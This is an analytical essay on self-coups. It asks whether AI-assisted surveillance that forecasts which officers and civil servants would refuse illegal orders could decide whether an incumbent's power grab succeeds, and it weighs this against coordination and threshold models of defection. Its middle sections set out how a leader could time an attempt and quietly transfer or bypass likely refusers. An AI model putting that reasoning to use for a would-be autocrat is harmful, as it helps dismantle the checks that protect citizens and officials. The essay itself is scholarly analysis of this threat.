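# Surveillance of elite and military loyalty as the incumbent's main advantage in a self-coup

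## What a self-coup is and why it depends on other people's obedience

A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader against parliament, the courts or an election result to keep or expand power. It is also called an autogolpe, from the Spanish, or an executive coup. The term became famous in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree, with army tanks around the congressional building. In July 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and he later rewrote the constitution. Self-coups in democracies more often than not mark a turn toward autocratic rule, according to *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, a *Journal of Democracy* article that starts from Saied's case.

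No president can carry out a self-coup alone. A decree closing a parliament does nothing until somebody locks the doors, and the people sent to lock them may refuse. Leaders have always had to guess who would refuse. AI systems that read officials' messages and estimate their mood might help leaders predict this more reliably. The value of such predictions depends on what self-coups are, how often they work and who stops the ones that fail.

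### Where the line runs

An ordinary coup targets the leader. The standard definition, from Powell and Thyne (2011), covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. A president who shuts parliament does not meet this definition, because nobody is trying to unseat him.

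In *Asia Times*, the political scientists Chin and Wright (2024), who catalogue coups since the Second World War, describe self-coups as "coups in reverse". As with other coups, Chin and Wright require a concrete, illegal act that outsiders can observe, but in a self-coup the leader commits or sponsors it against other people in the regime.

The requirement of illegality excludes power grabs made through constitutional procedures. Chin and Wright therefore leave out President Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got his term limit extended with the courts' approval in 2017, though they grant that such a step may damage democracy. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, also require coercion or the threat of it. They classify emergency decrees, and laws by which a loyal majority gradually removes the checks on its own president, as executive overreach, but accept that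 overreach can have the same result as a self-coup.

Court approval affects what subordinates have to decide, though it can look like a technicality, particularly where the leader appointed the judges. An official who registers a candidate whom the constitutional court has cleared is following the law, but an officer ordered to keep legislators out of their chamber has to choose between the order and the law, and a leader would want to predict that choice.

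### How many there have been, and how many worked

Chin and Wright count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the decade before December 2024. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Their dataset was still forthcoming when they gave these figures, and no newer release seems to have replaced them. The figure for ordinary coups looks reliable, since the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs to early 2026, lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts.

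The four-in-five success rate may overstate how easy a self-coup is, because leaders who expect to fail mostly do not try. The rate also depends heavily on which cases are counted.

Zhu (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, defines "autocoup" differently, as any case in which a leader stays, or tries to stay, beyond the term originally allowed, whether or not the extension is formally legal. *Autocoups Redefined* (Zhu, 2024) argues that a legitimate change to the rules would apply only to later leaders, so an extension that benefits the sitting one is suspect however lawful it looks. Zhu's definition therefore includes term extensions approved by parliament and courts, which Chin and Wright exclude, but omits power grabs that leave the leader's term unchanged. Zhu lists Fujimori because the 1993 constitution let him run again; closing Congress the year before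 would not have qualified on its own.

On this definition, Zhu finds 83 autocoups between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. Thirty took place in democracies. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2022), the broadest inventory in the field and one of Zhu's main sources, lists 495 events in which 279 leaders expanded their power. Zhu discarded 229 of its 279 cases because the leaders did not try to stay in office longer. The largest group among the remaining cases is 37 leaders who tried to change the rules to allow their own re-election. It includes leaders such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who served a second term and left office.

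Chin and Wright's cases look quite different. Relatively few involve term limits, over half are attacks on the legislature or the judiciary, and around 40% are attempts to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. The two similar success rates therefore largely describe different events, and their agreement may be little more than coincidence. The lists clearly overlap on leaders who refuse to accept a lost election, and the record of those attempts is poor. Zhu's table shows three attempts and no successes, though the accompanying text gives one success in four.

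Pion-Berlin and colleagues count 33 self-coups from 1951 to 2021, of which 25 succeeded. In dictatorships, 18 of 21 succeeded, but in presidential democracies only two of seven did, which is hard to reconcile with Chin and Wright's figure of four in five.

The number of failures is similar in both studies. Chin and Wright's rate implies nine at most, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe six, among nine attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Chin and Wright count many more successes, probably because they include quieter cases. They say that election interference and attacks on opposition parties are much more common in their data than declarations of emergency, and a definition that requires coercion against another branch of government would exclude many of these more common cases.

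In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) used eight existing datasets to identify 147 self-coups, selecting events that were sudden and illegal and in which the leader took a direct part. Goldsmith says researchers do not even agree on where and when self-coups have happened.

| Source | What it counts | Years | Cases | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grabs by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | over 80% |
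| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercive moves against another branch, all regimes | 1951–2021 | 33 | 76% |
| Zhu | Stays beyond the original term, legal or not, all regimes | 1945–2023 | 83 | 77% |
| Goldsmith | Sudden illegal power grabs by national leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 | – |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Leader-driven expansions of power, gradual ones included | 1918–2019 | 495 | – |

Two in seven is likely the more relevant figure for a president who plans to break the law openly and by force, but seven cases are too few to give a reliable estimate.

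### Whose obedience an incumbent needs

Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that armed forces can overthrow a government on their own, while a president needs accomplices. This is partly because a president may be able to use force only through other people. It is also because an unconstitutional order has no court backing, and the legislators or judges it targets will not comply voluntarily.

Unit commanders decide whether troops move, and police officers decide whether to arrest anyone. Leaders of the president's party can supply a majority to approve the self-coup afterwards, or join the opposition and impeach the president. Civil servants, prosecutors and election officials turn decrees into paperwork that other people will act on. Broadcasters decide whether to present the announcement to the country as settled fact or as one politician's claim.

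Whose obedience a leader needs depends on the plan. When Nayib Bukele of El Salvador wanted to force a loan through the Legislative Assembly in 2020, he walked in with 50 armed soldiers and police. After losing the election that November, Donald Trump needed Justice Department officials to say there had been irregularities, state officials to reopen their counts, and finally his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject the results, but they refused.

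Withdrawing support in this way is defection, and most forms of it are milder than mutiny. A commander can refuse outright, or ask for the order in writing and wait. Stalling is hard to punish because it looks like incompetence. An official can resign, or warn the people on the arrest list. A legislator can vote with the other side. During South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024, some soldiers refused orders, others stalled on purpose, and members of the president's party voted to end it, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute.

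Chin and Wright report that most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect, though their finding covers at most nine failed self-coups. It is nearly true by definition that somebody defected, since a self-coup that everybody obeyed could hardly fail, so the finding is informative because it identifies who the defectors are. Crowds also matter, partly because soldiers get nervous when masses fill the streets, and some of them change sides.

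Pion-Berlin and colleagues go further and argue that the armed forces decide whether a self-coup succeeds. Of the nine attempts they study under more or less democratic governments, the three lasting successes (Pakistan in 1958, Uruguay in 1973, Peru in 1992) all had military support, and five of the six failures lacked it. In the other failure, soldiers stood by Bukele, but he backed down a few days later when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

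The pattern is striking, but the table makes the causation look clearer than it is. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to dismiss the Supreme Court, and Congress voted a few weeks later to depose him. The army withdrew its support only when he refused to go, and then escorted him out of the palace. Military refusal can therefore follow a leader's defeat as well as cause it. GIGA reports a more cautious consensus among scholars that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces, which leaves open whether that support is enough.

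### What makes defectors hard to spot

A leader who wants to identify defectors beforehand faces the problem of preference falsification, in which people publicly profess views they do not privately hold, usually out of fear or ambition. An officer whose next promotion depends on the president has good reason to praise him, so the praise is weak evidence of loyalty. Punishing doubt more heavily makes people even less likely to voice it.

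Rulers have long dealt with unreliable officers by coup-proofing, which means arranging appointments, rival forces and surveillance so that the military cannot easily remove them. One form is counterbalancing, in which the ruler splits the armed and security services into separate bodies. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the puzzle of how dictators manage this despite the significant risk that the military will retaliate. Coup-proofing helps defend a president against plotters, but an army too divided to overthrow him will not necessarily arrest legislators on his orders.

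Any method of sorting the loyal from the disloyal makes two kinds of mistakes, whether a secret policeman or a language model applies it. It can flag a loyal person as a likely defector (a false positive) or clear a likely defector (a false negative). The number of each depends on the base rate, which is the share of the group who would defect.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 officers would refuse an illegal order, and a screening method correctly classifies nine in ten of the refusers and nine in ten of the others. It catches 45 refusers and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 officers who would have obeyed, so about two in three of the officers it flags are flagged by mistake. If 500 of the 1,000 would refuse, the same method flags 450 officers correctly and only 50 by mistake, but it misses 50 refusers, any of whom might command the unit outside parliament.

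An officer can be loyal to the president or to the constitution. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, Trump made loyalty his test of a good officer and spoke of "his generals", though their oath was to the constitution. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked with him through a square from which the authorities had just forcibly cleared protesters. Anyone assessing officers by that walk would have judged Milley reliable. But he then apologized publicly, and in November he told an audience, "We do not take an oath to a king or a queen." After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the service chiefs jointly declared that any act to disrupt the constitutional process was against the law.

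Monitoring might measure loyalty to the president or obedience to the chain of command. A program that searches messages for complaints about the president measures attachment to him. But an officer who admires the president can still refuse to close parliament, and one who despises him can carry out any order from a superior. How someone would weigh an illegal order from a legal superior bears most directly on a self-coup, but most officers have little occasion to write about that until such an order arrives.

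Despite these difficulties, a sitting leader has many advantages over a plotter. Zhu attributes the high success rate of self-coups to incumbents' access to state resources, the time they have to win over elites, the legal cover for many of their steps, and their influence over courts, legislatures and security services. In Zhu's reading of the record, control of those institutions decides the outcome, and how flagrantly the leader breaks the rules matters less. An incumbent can also have officials watched, while a plotter has to sound out each recruit and risk approaching one who informs.

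## The case that foreseeing who will refuse is the incumbent's main advantage

A president planning a self-coup can learn far more about the country's officers than a colonel planning a coup can. On one view, this knowledge affects whether a self-coup succeeds more than any other advantage the president has, and AI could greatly increase it. The strongest version of the argument has six premises.

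1. An incumbent already has an office, a budget and command of the armed forces, and does not have to capture them.
2. What can still defeat the move is defection by the people who have to carry it out or approve it.
3. Those people hide whether they would defect.
4. The incumbent can lawfully observe many of them, and a plotter cannot.
5. AI lets a few people read and connect records that once needed a large staff.
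6. The incumbent can therefore choose when to act, and whom to remove or bypass first.

The argument for calling this foresight the main advantage, rather than one of several, is that the incumbent's other advantages cannot explain why some self-coups fail. Every incumbent has office, budget and command, including those whose self-coups failed. Subordinates' obedience varies, and a leader who could foresee it would attempt a self-coup only when it was going to work.

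That step is a little too quick, because a president with a devoted army can succeed without knowing in advance that it will obey. Foresight helps only if it changes what the leader does, so the argument depends mostly on premise 6.

No published text appears to make the whole argument. The argument draws on research on self-coups, bureaucracy and AI, and some of its premises have much better published support than others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists ways that AI could help a head of state dismantle checks on power. The list includes selective law enforcement, wider surveillance, replacing employees with AI systems, better political strategy and control over what people hear, but not forecasting which people would refuse. The closest it comes is a remark that a head of state could use AI advice to assess which AI systems would help with a coup.

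The omission is only weak evidence against the argument. Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to replace soldiers and civil servants altogether. A leader who can replace people has less need to predict who will refuse, so forecasting matters more while humans still hold those jobs.

### Why subordinates matter and are hard to read

Premise 2, that defection matters, has the most defenders. Besides scholars of self-coups, several writers on AI and government rely on it, because they fear what would happen if people could no longer refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that security forces restrain a government partly by refusing particular orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that a US president would struggle to get active military help for an executive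 coup, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 probably prevented something worse.

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* gives reasons why American officials might refuse illegal orders. The law protects them from punishment at work for refusing to break it, a later administration could prosecute them for obeying, and they have political, moral and social commitments of their own. Legal protection and the risk of prosecution depend largely on a person's post, so a competent lawyer could estimate them from an organization chart, without surveillance. Personal commitments are harder to find out.

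Rulers have often judged loyalty by visible signs, such as shared ethnicity or a history of favors. *La surveillance* (Dongmo, 2025), a study of why Cameroon's army has stayed out of power, gives two examples of such signs misleading a ruler. Mamadi Doumbouya, who overthrew President Alpha Condé of Guinea in 2021, was Malinké like Condé and led a favored unit. Brice Oligui Nguema, who overthrew Ali Bongo in Gabon, came from the same province as Bongo and had enjoyed privileges under both him and his father. Both men seized power rather than refusing an illegal order, but their cases suggest that a leader can misjudge even people he has promoted himself.

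### Nagawa's argument about civil servants

The fullest published support for the middle of the argument is *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*. Nagawa, a political researcher at Stanford, starts from the idea that people often overlook how much civil servants do to protect democracy. Politicians cannot see exactly what officials want or do, which leaves officials some room to work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate when a leader abuses power.

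Nagawa argues that AI lets illiberal leaders find and punish large numbers of officials whom they consider disloyal. Governments now gather more information about their employees, and AI can combine and search large sets of records that different offices once kept separately. Drawing on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting bureaucratic autonomy need updating.

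A minister who could see exactly what officials were doing could tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay. Knowing what they wanted would let the minister keep sensitive files away from those who would resist. Merged records seem likely to help more with detecting behavior, since computer systems may record when an official leaks a document or holds it for three weeks. Preferences leave less evidence, and a self-coup planner needs to know them before anyone has resisted.

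Punishment also needs less accuracy than forecasting. A leader who dismisses 200 officials for disloyalty may be wrong about half of them and still frighten everyone else into compliance. So Nagawa's warning could be right even if AI identifies the disloyal poorly. The claim about self-coups depends more on accuracy, because a leader who misjudges the officer outside parliament may fail.

Nagawa's point also differs slightly from premise 3, in which officials actively disguise their preferences. Nagawa says only that politicians cannot see those preferences well.

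### What an incumbent can see, and with how many people

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that an incumbent can lawfully observe subordinates, at least in the United States. He contends that practical limits have always constrained presidents more than constitutional ones. Career officials can stall, misread guidance, or not know what the president wants. But the government manages federal email centrally, and employees have limited expectations of privacy in their work communications. He therefore reads the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, as permitting most surveillance of those communications.

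Rozenshtein notes that the Trump administration used AI in 2025 to assess whether employees' work was mission critical, and infers that such AI can also assess tone, sentiment, loyalty or dissent. The inference seems reasonable for tone and sentiment, but it is weaker for loyalty in a constitutional crisis, because an official's account of last week's work describes their job rather than how they would act in a crisis.

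This access is also limited to the executive branch. When Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, both Justice Department officials and state officials refused him, but only the Justice Department officials used federal systems. Legislators, judges and party leaders are mostly out of reach too. The premise therefore applies best to soldiers and civil servants, and least to the politicians who might vote a self-coup down.

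A coup plotter has no access to people comparable to the incumbent's, which might help explain why self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups. But most of those self-coups took place before governments could use AI to read people's email. If foreseeing who will refuse explains the gap, incumbents managed it through personal acquaintance, informers and secret police, and AI would add to an advantage they already had.

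There is a strong case that AI makes surveillance cheaper (premise 5). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of large-scale surveillance, and finds that both democracies and autocracies centralize administrative data and use it for law enforcement and political punishment. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), language models have made text classification, sentiment analysis and social network mapping widely accessible. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven to show how much labor can be saved. In this Pentagon program for analyzing video, 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000.

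None of this measures how well AI assesses loyalty. The systems that Sania and colleagues studied include license-plate readers and facial-recognition vans, and recognizing a face is a much better-defined problem than predicting who will refuse.

A smaller staff helps with secrecy as well as cost. If 2,000 analysts had to read officers' correspondence for signs that they might resist an illegal order, some would probably work out what the president had in mind, and any of them could leak it. A staff of twenty carefully chosen people would be less likely to leak the plan.

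### A person who would refuse has no plot to uncover

Governments have long experience of plot detection, finding people who are already conspiring against them. Dongmo argues that effective surveillance is the determining factor in why Cameroon has had only one coup attempt, which failed in April 1984, although surveillance works in combination with repression, privileges and selective appointments. It covers soldiers, and political figures who could mobilize people and give the army a pretext to step in.

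Loyalty forecasting is a different task, and success at plot detection is poor evidence that a government could do it.

| | Plot detection | Loyalty forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | Soldiers and politicians who might seize power, and their contacts | Everyone whose cooperation the self-coup needs, including prosecutors, clerks and the president's own legislators |
| What the watcher looks for | A secret plan already under way | A likely response to an order that nobody has given |
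| Base rate | Usually tiny | Anything from a few people to most of them, depending on the order |
| Evidence | Meetings, recruitment, money, informers | Past conduct, opinions, career, personal circumstances |
| Missing someone | The leader may lose power or be killed | Trivial for a minor post, possibly fatal to the attempt for a key one |
| Flagging the wrong person | An innocent person may go to prison | The leader loses a willing subordinate and may create an enemy |

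Conspirators leave traces because they have to recruit, meet and agree on a date. An officer who would refuse to clear a parliament needs nobody's help and has nothing to confess. She may not yet know that she would refuse. If asked beforehand, she might honestly say that she follows orders. Her decision when the order comes could depend on how it is worded, what her legal adviser tells her, and whether she recognizes anyone in the crowd.

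Dongmo's starting assumption, that soldiers are rational people whose loyalty shifts with circumstances and opportunities, supports the same conclusion. If he is right, even an accurate reading of an officer's views in March may be out of date by June.

Investigators of a plot can also check their suspicions, for example by searching a house for weapons. A forecast of who will refuse stays untested until the leader gives the order, so people and AI systems have few past cases to learn from.

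Predicting who will refuse is easier than detecting plotters in one respect, though, because refusers are more common. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that political prediction always produces errors, especially when credible threats are rare. Suppose a method correctly classifies 90% of the people in each group and is applied to 1,000 officers. If three of them are plotting, it will flag about 100 innocent officers along with the plotters, and about 97% of its accusations will be wrong. If 300 of them would refuse to move against parliament, it will correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 70, so only about one accusation in five will be wrong. This comparison is too favorable to forecasting, because it assumes the same accuracy for both tasks even though the evidence for predicting refusal is much poorer.

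### Choosing when to act

Suppose a president needs eight of the twelve garrison commanders around the capital to go along with suspending parliament. In January, analysts estimate that five would. After a terrorist attack in April, the estimate rises to nine, and the president acts. Had he waited until July, it would have fallen to six. He has not had to persuade or dismiss anyone, so the opposition has had nothing to notice.

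For this purpose a total can be enough, and a total may be easier to get right than a list of names. Return to the earlier example of 1,000 officers, of whom 50 would refuse. A method that classified nine in ten correctly flagged 140 people and was wrong about 95 of them. But anyone who knew its error rates could work backward. If R is the number who would refuse, then

0.9R + 0.1(1,000 − R) = 140,

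which gives R = 50. The count comes out right on average even though most of the names are wrong. The catch is that the president has to know the error rates, and until people have obeyed or refused a similar order there is little to measure them against. A total is also less useful if everything depends on one particular brigade.

In January the forecast amounted to a warning not to act, and such a warning can be worth as much to the president as encouragement. Chin and Wright report in *Asia Times* that leaders who fail at self-coups rarely keep office for long. The army removed Dumarsais Estimé of Haiti in 1950, and Congress removed Pedro Castillo of Peru in 2022. In their data, only one leader stayed for more than a year. This was Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who after the flawed election of 1994 had to accept a new one in 1996 without running in it. (Bukele also stayed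 in office after backing down in 2020, so they presumably do not class that episode as a failed self-coup.)

A little arithmetic shows what foresight does to the decision. Let G be what the leader gains from success and L what failure costs, both compared with doing nothing, and let p be the chance of success. Acting is worthwhile only if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L).

If failure is three times as bad for a president as success is good, he needs better than a 75% chance of success to attempt a self-coup. If he thinks the odds are even, he will therefore leave parliament alone. With a perfect forecast, he would go ahead in the half of cases where the attempt would succeed.

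A president reckless enough to go ahead on even odds attempts fewer self-coups with the forecast than without it. But the attempts he gives up are the ones that would have failed and probably removed him from office, so he stays in power and can try again later. Not knowing who will refuse therefore deters leaders, at least those who care about the odds, and reliable forecasting would weaken that deterrent.

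### Choosing whom to remove or bypass

An incumbent needs to know which officials are likely to refuse before he can work around them. Suppose a president wants opposition leaders arrested, and any of three prosecutors could approve the warrants. If the ministry predicts that one of them would probably refuse and alert the press, it could promote her to a distant post months beforehand, or leave her where she is and send the papers to a colleague. Either way, she would not be asked to approve the warrants.

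Leaders already remove people they distrust. After Trump dismissed General CQ Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Cohn (2025) observed in *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense* that firing commanders for perceived disloyalty is often part of a strategy to consolidate power, even though it weakens the military. A leader can do this on suspicion alone, without a reliable forecast of who will refuse.

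A good forecast of who will refuse would let a president remove fewer people. A mass purge strips the army of many competent officers and alerts everyone that something is coming, while three transfers look like routine rotation. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) summarizes research finding that surveillance makes both repression and co-optation (buying support with money or favors) more precise and cost-effective. By the same logic, a president could spend favors on wavering officials and dismiss only those set on refusing. However, that research concerns how authoritarian governments control the public, and elites who know each other may be quicker to notice such targeting.

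Removing likely refusers can also make it harder to judge when to act. Each removal may change the minds of those who remain, so an estimate that nine of ten commanders are willing may no longer hold after the incumbent dismisses the tenth. The incumbent must also predict what the replacement will do, perhaps from a much thinner record.

### What would make the premises false

| Premise | Defenders in print | What would make it false |
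|---|---|---|
| 1. The incumbent already has office, budget and command | Zhu, and largely undisputed | The leader holds office in name only, or has lost control of the money or the army before acting |
| 2. Defection is what can defeat the move | Chin and Wright; Forethought; Lawfare | Self-coups mostly fail while subordinates remain obedient, for example because a court rules against the leader; or machines replace the people who could refuse |
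| 3. People hide whether they would defect | Nagawa, in part | Likely refusers say so openly, or most people have no settled intention to hide |
| 4. The incumbent can lawfully observe many of them | Rozenshtein, for US federal employees | The law protects their communications, or the people who matter work outside the executive branch |
| 5. AI lets a few people do the reading | Sania and colleagues; Rozenshtein; Nagawa | The records say too little about refusal, people learn what to avoid writing, or checking the results takes a large staff after all |
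| 6. The incumbent can use the knowledge to choose when and against whom to act | Cohn and Karpa and colleagues, for parts of the targeting argument; apparently nobody for timing | Replacements refuse as well, removals provoke new defections, or people decide only once they see what others are doing |

All six premises could be true without foresight being the incumbent's *main* advantage. Showing that it is the main one requires comparing leaders with similar powers, some of whom knew their subordinates' intentions much better than others. If the well-informed leaders failed about as often as the rest, or if most successful leaders had only a vague idea of who would follow them, then foresight would be useful, but something else would decide the outcome.

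## The case that obedience is decided by expectations on the day

Forecasting who will refuse makes sense only if something about people before the order arrives determines what they will do. On a rival view, an officer's choice depends mostly on what he thinks the other officers are about to do, and his private opinion of the president does little to predict his choice.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh developed this view in *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain why some military coups succeed and others fail. He studied soldiers attacking governments, so it is unclear how much of his argument applies to self-coups, in which presidents attack parliaments.

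### Choosing the side that will win

According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Singh's book, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about them. He rejects two ways people often picture a coup: as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

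Officers have good reasons to take the same side as each other. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that neither side wants a civil war that would ruin the country it hopes to rule, so both avoid heavy force and usually surrender or flee once they start losing. Guessing wrong is also very dangerous, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will work. An officer who detests the plotters may therefore join them because he thinks everyone else is joining.

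This is why plotters try to seize television and radio stations. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters announce they have already succeeded. The claim is usually premature, but if the commanders of key units believe it, they support the plotters and make it true. A broadcast also creates common knowledge, because each listener knows that the others have heard it too. Governments can use the same method. During the Spanish coup attempt of 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose the plotters, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating them.

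If Singh is right, a leader's most valuable skill is making success look certain. Knowing who privately likes him matters much less.

### How good the evidence is

Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and found a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control. He also spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that probably had popular support, such as democracies and governments with fast-growing economies. Once an attempt began, soldiers rarely considered how civilians would react.

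Those statistics use rough proxies for public opinion. They do not show that officers' own opinions, which a loyalty forecaster would try to read, are irrelevant. The evidence for that comes from the Ghanaian interviews, where Orbach reports that most officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They may well have been telling the truth, but an officer looking back has an obvious reason to say he acted for the sake of his soldiers rather than for a faction.

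The correlation between projecting control and coup success is also hard to interpret, because plotters who already have many friends in the capital's garrison will find it easier to take the radio station and look unbeatable. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Singh attributes this to generals' greater influence over what other officers hear, but generals usually command more troops too.

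Orbach, a historian, accepts much of Singh's theory but objects that seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana and that its dataset leaves out everything before 1950. He offers two earlier cases in which political belief mattered. On July 20, 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Many other officers were inclined to believe the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them, until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. That fits Singh's account, but both sides also assumed that soldiers who admired Hitler would not follow their generals against him while he lived, so the conspirators' later claims of universal support did not sound credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were considering joining a revolt until the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush it.

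In both cases political belief mattered partly because everyone knew about it. A German general could safely assume that other generals knew how the troops felt about Hitler. A secret opinion cannot influence colleagues in that way. A leader would mainly learn about secret opinions from surveillance, and on Singh's account those have the least effect on the day.

The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to explain with Singh's theory, because the plotters took over a major television station and broadcast their statement but still lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. In the On the Media interview, Singh pointed out that the plotters had left the channel CNN Türk on the air, and had a newscaster read an anonymous statement instead of putting a general on camera. Both explanations are plausible, but almost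 any failed coup will have had something wrong with its broadcast, so the theory is difficult to refute.

### Ten commanders

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how people act when they react to what others do. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he will. The threshold reflects everything that affects his choice, including his convictions, his fear of punishment and his career. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, but the model works the same way for a smaller group of commanders.

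Suppose a president orders ten commanders to send troops against parliament, and each can see who has refused so far. One commander will refuse even if he is alone. Another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a commander who needs nine. The first commander's refusal is enough for the second, their two refusals are enough for the third, and this continues until all ten have refused.

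If only the first commander's threshold changes, from 0 to 1, every commander waits for someone else to refuse first, so nobody refuses and the president gets complete obedience. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

In symbols, let F(r) be the number of commanders whose threshold is r or less. If r(t) of them have refused at one moment, then at the next moment

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

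and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original group F(0) = 1, so refusals start and continue up to ten. In the changed group F(0) = 0, so they never start.

This makes refusals hard to forecast. The forecaster has to distinguish a man who would refuse alone from a man who would refuse if one colleague did, and their emails would probably look the same. Small errors about the other commanders matter too. Suppose analysts place each commander correctly nine times in ten and otherwise put his threshold one step too high. In the original group, they get the number of refusals right only if they make no mistakes, which happens 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. About four times in ten, they will predict that fewer than half of the commanders will refuse, when all of them will.

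When officers react to each other, errors in predicting what each will do no longer cancel out, and a single error can change the forecast for everyone. Predicting only how many officers will obey therefore loses much of the advantage it seemed to have over predicting which ones will.

The same arithmetic also supports the claim that foresight is the incumbent's main advantage. If the president identifies the commander with threshold 0 and replaces him with someone who will obey whatever happens, the number of refusals falls from ten to zero. Identifying the right man helps a good deal here, though perhaps less than it seems, because replacing any of the ten would reduce refusals. Replacing the man with threshold 5 would leave five refusals, and replacing a commander at random would leave 4.5 on average.

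Some groups are less sensitive to any one member. Suppose four commanders would refuse alone and the other six would refuse once three people had. All ten refuse, and analysts who slightly misjudge one of them still predict this correctly. But replacing one commander is nearly useless, because the other nine refuse anyway. Removing one person can change the outcome only in a group where misjudging one person can change the forecast, so precise targeting is most useful where forecasts are least reliable.

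Fragile groups may be fairly common. Granovetter also modeled 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were closely bunched, at most about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

Someone outside the group can also start a chain of refusals. In the case where all ten commanders obey because nobody will go first, a respected retired general could publicly condemn the order. If the commanders count him as one refusal, the two with threshold 1 will refuse too, and soon all ten will have refused. To forecast whether the commanders will obey, the president would have to predict the actions of everyone whose example they might notice.

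### Whether refusal can be known in advance at all

Granovetter warned that thresholds are "difficult to measure with confidence before the behavior actually occurs." They also depend on the situation. A commander might refuse to fire on a crowd even if no one else does, but refuse to guard an empty building only after eight others have refused.

But researchers have had some success in predicting thresholds. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard methods. Above half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to 100% accurate.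 Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the events they were meant to predict.

Even rough knowledge of individuals might therefore be enough, at least for groups that are not too fragile. But Dozier had a record of 18 villages that had already made the choice, and a president planning a self-coup has no such record.

The model also assumes that people follow exact rules, which real people do not. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting against his threshold. This often made large groups easier to predict, though they expected critics to assume the opposite. With exact thresholds, some groups of 100 stalled and others did not, purely because of who happened to be in them. With a little randomness, somebody eventually acted early at each point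 where a group would have stalled, and the whole group joined in.

Randomness reduced the variation in outcomes much less in small groups than in large ones. With ten members, outcomes varied almost as widely with randomness as without it, even after 100 rounds in which everyone could see what others were doing and reconsider. This is a problem for a president whose plan depends on ten garrison commanders, who may have only a few hours to decide. He might better predict how thousands of police officers will behave.

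Many rulers have misjudged their support. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes how the Iranian revolution surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it could topple the Shah.

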